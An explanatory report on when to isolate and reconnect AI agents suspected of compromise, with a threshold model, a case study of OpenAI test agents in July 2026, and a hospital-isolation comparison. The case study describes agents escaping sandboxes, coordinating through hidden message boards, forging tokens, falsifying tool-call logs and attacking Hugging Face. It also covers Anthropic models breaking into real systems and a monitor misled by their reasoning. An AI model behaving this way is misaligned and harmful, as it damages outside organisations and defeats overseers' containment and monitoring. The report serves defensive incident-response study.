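# Quarantine and reconnection rules for AI agents suspected of compromise

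## What isolating and reconnecting an agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions, memory, tools and credentials that let it act, for example by reading mail, searching a database, placing an order or handing work to another agent. An operator who suspects that something is wrong with an agent can isolate it, which means cutting some or all of its connections to other agents, tools, data and networks. Later the operator has to decide whether the agent may be reconnected. A finding that it may, together with the supporting evidence, is called clearance. Medicine and computer security have long made such decisions, but written guidance for AI agents is recent. In 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten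 voluntary practices. It advises AI developers to build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity.

A hypothetical company has six agents. One buys supplies by comparing quotes, drafting orders and paying invoices up to a limit. It shares a folder and a message channel with the other five, which handle stock, contracts, shipping, budgets and accounts. One morning it starts asking the accounts agent to change suppliers' bank details, and it asks the contracts agent for files it has never used. Nobody knows why. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a supplier's quote, or the model may have produced the requests with no outsider involved.

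### The parts that can be at fault

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) separates the model, which does the inference and planning, from everything around it, and argues that a security analysis has to cover the two together. For the purchasing agent, that means checking five things.

The model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to an input. Isolating them means taking that version of the model out of service wherever it runs, which may stop all six agents at once if they share it. A company that rents its model from a provider usually cannot inspect the weights and can only stop sending requests to that version. The replacement has to be a different model, or an earlier version that there is reason to trust, because a fresh copy of the same file has the same weights.

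The instructions include the operator's standing prompt, the start-up files and settings, and the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. The operator isolates them by locking the files and stopping the agent from loading them, then replaces them with a reviewed copy from the company's archive. Matsuoka recounts how Amazon Web Services did something similar in July 2025. An attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent. A syntax error kept the instruction from running. Amazon removed the text, issued a new version, and revoked the token, which the attacker could otherwise have used again.

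An agent's memory is whatever it carries from one session to the next: saved notes, summaries of old conversations, and the index of documents it searches. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, calls for separate storage and encryption keys for each type of agent, which lets an operator disconnect one memory and leave the others running. A related FINOS catalogue warns that malicious instructions in memory can persist across sessions and users. The obvious replacement for a compromised memory is a known-good state, a saved copy that there is independent reason to believe predates the compromise. Matsuoka prefers to rebuild memory from records of known origin, because restoring a whole database may bring back the hidden instruction. Either way, the company loses some information, such as six months of notes on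 which suppliers deliver late.

Tools are the functions through which an agent acts, and credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept its actions. An operator isolates a tool by disabling it and a credential by getting its issuer to revoke it. Deleting the agent's copy of a key doesn't stop an attacker who has another copy. To reconnect the agent, the operator replaces the old keys with new ones, with narrower permissions where possible, and restores the tools from versions that the company specified in advance.

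The agent has also left files in the shared folder, messages in five inboxes, draft orders and perhaps a scheduled task. Anything it leaves behind that can restart the trouble is residue. The operator isolates residue by making the folder read-only and holding the messages until someone has checked them, then restores or deletes the items one by one. Matsuoka gives an example of stubborn residue, though it came from ordinary malware rather than an agent. In May 2026 a program called Mini Shai-Hulud, which had infected about 323 packages in a public code library, wrote start-up commands into the settings of a coding agent and a code editor. Those commands stole credentials again at the start of each session and looked for more projects to copy themselves into. Clearing the conversation or swapping the model would not have removed them.

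The way to remove a compromise depends on where it is. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, traces an injected prompt to the session, poisoned documents to the search index, and abuse of cloud services to the access token. Closing the session deals only with the injected prompt. Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent. Matsuoka reports that in August 2025, malware in a software package called Nx tried to start the coding agents already installed on victims' machines and use them to find sensitive files. Rebuilding those agents would not have removed the malware.

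### Compromise and misbehaviour

An agent is compromised when it serves an attacker's instructions or when someone has altered it without authority. Misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised action that no attacker caused. Raunak and Cihon (2026) draw a similar line in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation, between incidents in which AI is attacked and those in which its use or malfunction does the harm. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. Under this definition, action caused by prompt injection or a backdoor counts as directed by an adversary. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears.

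Suppose the purchasing agent's odd requests came from invisible text in a supplier's quote, which the agent saved to its notes. The text didn't change the weights, so once the operator wipes the notes and deletes the quote, the next session starts without the instruction to change bank details. Wiping the memory is not enough if nobody planted anything and the requests came from the agent's training. For example, the operator may have told the agent to eliminate late payments, and training may have left the model disposed to bypass anyone who keeps it from meeting a target. That disposition is in the weights, so wiping the memory erases only the record of this episode. The next copy, given the same target and obstacles, is likely to behave the same way.

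Matsuoka cites experiments of the second kind, in which Anthropic placed models from several developers in corporate scenarios where harmful action seemed to be the only way to reach a goal. Some models chose blackmail or leaked information, but they almost never did so when the conflict was removed. Because the scenarios were designed to leave the models no obvious alternative, the results are little evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in deployment. The results do show that a disposition can stay hidden during ordinary work and appear when conditions change, which makes it harder to clear an agent by watching it do ordinary work.

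An attack can be harder to fix than misbehaviour, depending on where the fault is. A backdoor planted by an attacker sits in the weights, so every deployment of the affected model shares it. Misbehaviour can come from a badly written instruction that the operator fixes in ten minutes. The fault's location determines what to replace, though its cause still matters for judging whether someone will try again.

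Operators often won't know the cause at the start. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor for US intelligence agencies, Brennen (2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks and says every system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. Brennen also reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. That count relies on press reports and predates today's agents, which read and act on text from strangers, so it is a poor guide to how often a strange request means an agent has been hijacked. It still gives operators a reason not to clear an agent merely because they found no attacker. They can isolate an agent without a diagnosis, since withdrawing permissions and blocking traffic restrain it whether it is hijacked or misbehaving on its own. Reconnecting it without a diagnosis is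 harder to justify unless they are prepared to replace every part.

### Degrees of isolation

Most ways to restrict an agent leave some of its work intact, so an operator rarely has to choose between full service and none. FINOS recommends designing systems to continue with reduced capability when one agent fails. The main options for restricting the purchasing agent are as follows.

| Degree | What it stops | Lost service | Lost evidence |
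|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes to files, orders and records | Staff enter orders themselves; the agent can still look things up | Very little |
| No messages to peers | Requests to the other five agents | Joint work waits or goes through staff | Later exchanges with peers, which might have shown what the requests were for |
| Revoked credentials | Payments, mail and anything else that needs a login | Purchasing stops; issuing new keys takes time | Little if the systems log failed attempts, though an attacker may notice and withdraw |
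| Paused process | All activity by the agent | The whole service, but it can resume quickly | New behaviour; the contents of working memory survive |
| Full shutdown | All activity, and the process itself | The whole service, plus the time to restart or rebuild | Working memory, unless someone copied it first |

These measures cannot be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest. An attacker who has copied the agent's keys can use them from anywhere, so pausing the agent but leaving its keys valid may protect the company less than revoking the keys and letting the agent run. An agent with read-only access can still leak what it reads if it can communicate with outside systems. Matsuoka's first steps for a serious case are therefore to revoke credentials, deny outgoing connections, switch off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, make shared storage read-only, and isolate the affected machines.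 The company can take all of these steps before anyone has found the malicious instruction.

Clearing an agent will depend on evidence that a hasty shutdown can erase, because its current conversation and half-finished results may exist only in the running process. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attackers who use AI agents to break into networks, urges organisations to practise capturing disk images and memory quickly, and to designate people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. The same preparation would help a company that suspects its own agent. Matsuoka also recommends that investigators record digital fingerprints of the model, prompts, tools, memory and settings, and keep logs where the agent cannot reach them. Storing logs separately matters more when a company follows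 the advice of NIST, NSA and CISA to use single-use infrastructure. A single-use machine is easy to replace, but deleting it also deletes any records stored on it.

A company may also have reason to leave a suspect agent running under watch. Brennen lists the choice between surveillance and interdiction among the things an incident policy should settle in advance. If the company removes the purchasing agent's payment rights and has a person read every outgoing message, the agent might reveal which bank account the attacker wants the money in. But the longer the agent runs, the more chance there is that the reader will miss something.

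### Isolation and quarantine

In public health, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services's *What is the difference between isolation and quarantine?*, isolation separates people who are sick with a contagious disease from people who are not. Quarantine separates people who were exposed and restricts their movement to see whether they become sick. Exposed people may have the disease without showing symptoms.

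In this report, as in computing generally, "isolation" means cutting an agent's connections for any reason. Quarantine is the isolation of an agent that is suspect or was exposed, until its operator determines whether it is sound. The purchasing agent is quarantined for its actions. The other five may also need to be quarantined because of what they received, since a malicious message can pass from one agent to the next. If investigators confirm that the purchasing agent is compromised, its quarantine ends but it stays isolated.

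The medical comparison is weakest on time. A traveller who is still well after the incubation period is probably healthy, but a hidden instruction has no such time limit. In a hypothetical scenario from Matsuoka, agents work normally for months until a routine-looking email triggers the instruction.

### When to isolate

Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised, L the harm that isolation would prevent if it is, and C the cost of isolating it. Isolation costs C whether or not the suspicion is right. Leaving the agent connected costs nothing if it is sound and L if it is compromised, an expected loss of pL. Isolation is therefore the cheaper choice when

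pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

The same sum works for misbehaviour, with p as the probability of that.

Suppose that isolating the purchasing agent while engineers investigate costs $4,000 in staff time and late orders, and would prevent $200,000 in fraudulent payments if the agent is compromised. Isolation is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 4,000/200,000, or 2%. At 5%, the expected loss from leaving the agent connected is $10,000, so the operator should isolate it. At 1%, the expected loss is $2,000, which is less than isolation costs. An operator who follows this rule will isolate many agents that are not compromised. Just above the threshold, about 49 in 50 isolations are unnecessary, but the expected savings still exceed the cost.

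Doctors reason the same way about treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which doctors should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For the purchasing agent, B is $196,000, the harm prevented less the cost of isolation, and H is $4,000. B/H is therefore 49, which gives a threshold of 1/50, again 2%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples of how far thresholds can differ. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy, because it is so toxic. Isolating a purchasing agent for a day is more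 like treating malaria. For an agent that dispatches ambulances, C could be large enough to reverse the answer.

L includes only the harm that isolation would prevent. If half the fraudulent payments have already gone out, L falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to 4%. Counting only preventable harm also helps in choosing how far to isolate the agent. Suppose revoking only its payment rights costs $500 and prevents $150,000 of the $200,000 loss. That is worth doing if the probability is above 0.33%. Full isolation costs another $3,500 and prevents the remaining $50,000, so the extra step is worth taking only above 7%. At a probability of 3%, full isolation is better than doing nothing, but revoking only payment rights is better than either.

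None of these figures will be exact, and p is the least certain because there is no long record of past cases to estimate it from. The rule can still work with a rough estimate. If the threshold is 2%, an operator who can't tell whether the probability is 10% or 40% can still decide, because both are above the threshold.

### When to reconnect

Reconnection risks returning an agent to service while it is still compromised or disposed to misbehave, and the resulting harm can keep growing until somebody notices. Needlessly isolating a sound agent also does harm, but that harm ends when service resumes.

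For that reason, the 2% threshold for cutting an agent off does not apply to reconnecting it. Suppose the operator has wiped the purchasing agent's memory and issued new keys, and now puts the probability of compromise at 1%. In the decision to cut the agent off, L was the harm it could do during a short investigation, with engineers already looking at it. L now covers the harm it could do over all its future service, with the alarm closed and the staff back at other work. C is now the cost of keeping the agent offline longer. If a false clearance would cost $1,000,000 and another day offline costs $4,000, the threshold is 0.4%, so an agent at 1% should stay offline for now.

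An extra day in quarantine helps only if it is used to test or repair the agent. Otherwise, it adds $4,000 to the bill and leaves the probability of compromise at 1%. A test's value depends on its sensitivity, the share of compromised agents it detects. At a 1% probability of compromise, the expected loss from reconnecting is $10,000. A test with 50% sensitivity and no false alarms would avert $5,000 of that loss, more than the day costs, while 25% sensitivity would avert only $2,500. Repeating a weak test, as hospitals do before they release some patients from isolation, helps only if the repeats do not all miss the same cases.

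When no practical test is good enough, the operator can replace more of the agent, which lowers p, or restore less of its access, which lowers L. Matsuoka recommends restoring network and messaging access in steps, after issuing new credentials, checking the permission rules and running small-scale trials. The purchasing agent might spend its first month drafting orders that a person has to approve. If the agent was wrongly cleared, it would probably produce a strange draft order that the reviewer could reject before any money was spent.

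## The restart of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days earlier, OpenAI had found that its agents had taken control of an internal server. It shut the server down, rebuilt it and let the tests resume. OpenAI later published a technical report that dates these decisions, some to the minute.

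The tests came from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. The agents could install software from a package server running Artifactory on OpenAI's research network. Some agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on its commercial models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

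No outsider directed these agents, so their actions count as misbehaviour rather than compromise. The distinction is a little blurred, though, because many agents joined the attack after reading messages from other agents, much as a hijacked agent follows text from a stranger.

### The first shutdown

The agents began misusing the package server weeks before anyone isolated anything. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. The shared credentials OpenAI had given its agents for installing packages also let them read and answer the notes. By 26 May some agents had also used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around then, but OpenAI reports no shutdown in response.

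On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the server and created two administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other machines. They appear to have missed the new accounts, since OpenAI reports that it found evidence of an administrator-level takeover only in July. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

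In the isolation rule, pL > C, p was close to 1 on 27 June because responders had already established what the agents were doing. The decision therefore depended on whether the harm prevented by stopping the test (L) would outweigh the delay and wasted computing (C). OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have thought that scanning was normal in a hacking test and harmless on a research network. If so, they underestimated L. The alarm had worked, so a better one would not have helped.

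An outage prompted OpenAI to isolate the server eight days later. The agents' traffic overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas, and add-on programs that let agents run commands on the server. On 5 July they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a new server online about five and a half hours later, at 01:16 on 6 July. Over those two days it removed the shared credentials from new test runs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request they could send. Tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July agents reached a public website, and by that afternoon they were exchanging messages through a new channel, the names of folders on the server.

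OpenAI reports little evidence for this clearance. Its chronology lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. It does not record who made the attempts or whether anyone relied on them. The failures show that the server refused those requests, but they are weak evidence about what many agents would find with days to search. OpenAI reports no examination of the agents before the restart.

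### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted the only outside investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

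Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw could not give access to the flag. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the supposed scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

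On 10 July an agent discovered valid credentials for Hugging Face that were publicly visible online, and it shared them with the other agents through the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack, and more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours did so quickly. An operator isolating agents one by one would have fallen behind. Cutting off the package server would have stopped most of the exchange at once, because the agents communicated mainly through it.

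According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on 27 July. The passages quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, a period that included roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. The activity was uneven, with 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

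The attack ended without OpenAI's intervention. A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, though the METR and Redwood investigators could not establish why, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face closed the vulnerable paths, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion on 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that some matched.

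The outside investigation leaves much of OpenAI's account unchecked. Its scope, which OpenAI limited to 26 June through 13 July, excluded the training that produced the behaviour, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and could not run the research model. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did after the restart, but there is only OpenAI's account of why it allowed the restart.

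About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the record showed one command while another ran. The investigators found only small tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler falsifications. They also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. An operator deciding whether to clear an agent would face the same problems if it relied on logs that the agent could alter or on a review by another copy of the same model.

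### Why the restart failed

The simplest explanation, which strong evidence supports, is that OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and the agents found more. OpenAI says that after the restart, agents reached the internet through a separate, previously unknown vulnerability. In all, its report describes four previously unknown flaws in the package server that agents exploited between 26 June and 13 July. After the first of these, OpenAI had reason to expect others, because the agents had shown they could find flaws the server's developer had missed. Blocking the known route therefore reduced the chance of a repeat by less than it may have seemed to.

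The message channel did not depend on a flaw. An agent that could install packages could also create folders that other agents could see. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the product was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. A patch would not have closed the channel, so OpenAI would have had to give each agent a separate server or stop using the server, as it eventually did.

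Leftover flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why they kept looking for a way. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's report points to a possible cause in the model. The research agents that set up the new channel had been trained while the old channel and the route to the internet were open. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but any habit the model had learned from using them would have remained in its weights.

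OpenAI later searched the model's written reasoning from training for signs of such a habit. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

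These findings fit the training explanation without proving it. A more direct test would be to train a second copy of the model without the suspect episodes and see whether it behaved differently. METR has recommended such experiments, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI reports none for this incident. The tasks themselves could account for part of the behaviour, because an agent with an impossible task and a large budget has plenty of time to explore. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

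The agent that started the main message board seems to have devised its method of using folder names to ask for help, rather than remembered it. Its transcript shows that it had the idea about seven hours after it discovered that it could create folders. It did not know that other agents had started a smaller board earlier that day. Training could still have made it more inclined to look for other agents, without teaching it this method.

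An experiment at Anthropic gives some independent support to the idea that flawed training tasks contributed to OpenAI's incident. In September 2026, as part of an assessment of incidents involving its own models, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board with notes on how to carry it out. Eight of its production models never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. All the models had the same opportunity, so the training made the difference. But this was another company's model, and its training rewarded many kinds of cheating. The experiment also doesn't show whether exposure to a message board contributed to OpenAI's incident.

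If training was a cause, repairing the server would not have been enough. OpenAI would also have had to keep the research model out of the tests or go back to an earlier version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic did the latter in February, after its Mythos Preview model began to show signs of cheating on training tasks. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the tasks. For OpenAI, going back to a version from before the first message board might have meant discarding weeks of work.

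OpenAI also says that the incident-response leaders who made the decision did not know, when the company repaired the server, that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. But an internal team had seen activity on the board in late May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June. The company had the information for about six weeks without it reaching those leaders.

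Knowing about the message board might well have changed the leaders' decision. An unauthorised account and some add-on programs look like a break-in at one server, and the usual response is to repair the server. If the leaders had known that agents were using a board to teach one another how to get out, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would build another board. Even without knowing about the board, there was reason enough to ask whether the same model should go back to the same kind of test on 7 July, because by 5 July responders had evidence that agents had taken control of a server. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

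These explanations can all be true together. The remaining flaws are well documented, the effect of training is likely but untested, and the only evidence for the gap in the leaders' knowledge is OpenAI's own account. The last two matter most for the decision to reconnect because they suggest that OpenAI checked whether the old way out was closed but not whether the agents would look for a new one.

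### What the earlier agents left behind

On 13 July agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its access tokens, and OpenAI did not notice. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left in the server's cache. The files included an encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The later agents used them to forge an administrator token, which the server accepted.

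This is unusually clear evidence that leftover files alone can restart an incident. The agents that found the files ran on a different model, and in a different test run, from the agents that had left them. The agents could make a new administrator token whenever they wanted one, so they did not need to discover a flaw or keep a hidden program running. Replacing the signing key would have made the files useless, whereas replacing the research model on 14 July would have left them in place and so would not have prevented the restart.

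Clearing residue was also not enough by itself. OpenAI told the METR and Redwood investigators that the switch to a fresh server on 6 July had wiped the cache and erased all old messages. Agents built a new board within about two and a half days and filled it with material for future agents. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted its conventions, including a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them.

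### The second containment

The alert that led OpenAI to the problem came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine that hosted the package server. OpenAI did not yet know what the alert meant, but pausing the runs early would have taken little effort compared with replacing hundreds of secrets.

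Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas on the package server, that agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. This time OpenAI also acted against the model.

| | 5–7 July | From 19 July |
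|---|---|---|
| Tests | A pause, then a restart on 7 July | A block on ExploitGym; no automatic clearance for lower-risk hacking tests |
| Package server | A rebuild that closed the known flaws | Removal from the test environment |
| Network | Limits on some kinds of request | At first, no outbound access at all |
| Accounts | Revocation of the agents' credentials | Removal of 22 administrator accounts |
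| Residue | A fresh server without the old messages | 311 repositories disabled; new cluster, database and storage |
| Model | No step reported | Shutdown of all runs; weights locked down |

By 23 July teams had reported that they had shut down every workload that used the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also paused some aspects of training for two weeks. On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which was getting little traffic. Part of the family was still in use six days after the reported shutdown, which shows why an operator needs a list of every copy of a model and every place it runs.

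OpenAI now decides case by case whether models may run again. It requires a restricted environment and controls on the network, prompts, monitoring and review. In terms of the reconnection rule, these conditions mostly reduce L, the harm from a false clearance, and do less to establish p. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the new environment contains the agents, as OpenAI had also intended the old one to do.

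OpenAI also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot determine conclusively within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is a false alarm. Under this rule, it would have expected a pause on 27 June, because responders had confirmed that the alert was real. OpenAI plans to specify who may approve restoration, but does not state what evidence that person would need.

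### Tests of the production safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards on its commercial products would have helped. It built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a commercial product. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on transcripts from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tested.

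These results matter because GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale. They are evidence that an agent with the same weights can behave very differently when given different instructions, and that a reviewer could have spotted much of the activity. This gives some reason to treat the commercial version of Sol as less dangerous than the version in the tests.

They are weaker evidence for clearing the models themselves. OpenAI does not name the model it tested or give the original rate, so the remaining risk is unknown. If the original rate was 50%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.5%, or 100 agents in a batch of 20,000. The METR and Redwood investigators report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July and that a single agent started the main message board. A flag on an old transcript also does not show what the agent would have done after being blocked. Anthropic tested this with its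 Mythos 5 model and found that the model often attempted similar actions by another route, though its attempts were fairly simple.

The safeguards also don't make testing safe, because OpenAI turns them off to measure what a model can do and will presumably want to do so again. An agent that behaves well only with its safeguards on is not safe to return to such a test.

### What Anthropic halted after its own incidents

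OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, when it saw signs that Claude models might have reached the internet. It confirmed three incidents the next day. Anthropic acted on suspicion, whereas OpenAI's staff in June had let a confirmed case continue. But Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's experience, and its own incidents had gone unnoticed since April.

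The Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude model acted alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

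Anthropic resumed its internal evaluations after making changes that it described on 31 August. It added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, and it moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It also searched recent internal evaluations for escapes and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside systems, but it did find configuration errors that models had used. Outside partners had to accept further conditions before they could resume. They must check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, have the model try to escape from it under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. The last condition would have removed many of the tasks that led OpenAI's agents to look for a way out.

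Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments stayed offline pending manual review, and others pending a better monitor.

All these conditions apply to the places where models run. Anthropic does not say whether the models involved had to pass any test before returning to evaluations, or whether it withdrew any of them. It also restarted evaluations before it had settled on a diagnosis. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased, because they tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

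Later tests show that newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In 150 simulated runs of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that its simulation actively provokes bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. It does not say what rate would make a model fit to return.

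Anthropic's tests of monitors are also relevant to OpenAI's plans, because OpenAI's new alerts rely on software that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI's agents often described their cheating openly in their reasoning, so a monitor that read it might have caught them. A model that has wrongly concluded that its actions are harmless would be harder to catch that way.

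## Hospital patients with resistant bacteria: isolation, cohorting and release

Hospitals regularly decide whether a patient who may carry a drug-resistant microbe can rejoin other patients. They have published criteria for ending isolation, and researchers have followed some released patients to see how many were still carriers. OpenAI, by contrast, recorded little evidence to support restarting its tests in July 2026.

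The main microbes in this case are three kinds of bacteria and a yeast. Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) lives mainly in the nose. Vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE) and carbapenem-resistant Enterobacteriaceae (CRE) live mainly in the gut. The yeast, *Candida auris*, lives on the skin. A person can carry any of these microbes without symptoms, which doctors call colonisation, and still spread them through staff's hands, equipment and surfaces. Staff therefore depend on laboratory tests of swabs to identify carriers.

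### Isolation before the results

*Targeted vs Standard Contact Precautions and Transmission of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* (Huerta, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for MRSA that needs two nights of incubation. Waiting for the result before isolating a possible carrier leaves that person among other patients, so some hospitals isolate patients based on their history alone. At the hospital where Huerta and colleagues ran their trial, the usual rule was to isolate anyone who had carried MRSA or VRE in the previous three months. The *Dutch guideline for preventing nosocomial transmission of highly-resistant micro-organisms*, written for long-term care homes, keeps suspected carriers under extra precautions until their cultures come back negative.

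Isolation usually means contact precautions, where staff wear gowns and gloves in the patient's room and the patient gets a single room if one is free. When single rooms are scarce, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises giving them first to patients most likely to spread the microbe, such as those with diarrhoea or draining wounds.

The hospital also has to find the people a carrier may have exposed. CDC's *Screening Recommendations for Healthcare Facilities*, which cover *C. auris*, define contacts to include anyone who shared a room or unit with the carrier, even if the carrier has since left. Contacts also include anyone who had the same nurses during the same period and patients who used the same mobile equipment, such as an ultrasound machine. CDC prefers to test everyone on the unit at once because testing only the most likely contacts may miss carriers.

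### Cohorting

Cohorting means keeping patients with the same confirmed infection together, apart from everyone else and often with dedicated staff. Hospitals do it partly because they lack space. *Current infection control practices for multidrug resistant organisms (MDRO)* (2026), a survey of US hospitals, lists the availability of private rooms among the major barriers to containing resistant microbes. Cohorting also keeps nurses and equipment from moving between carriers and other patients.

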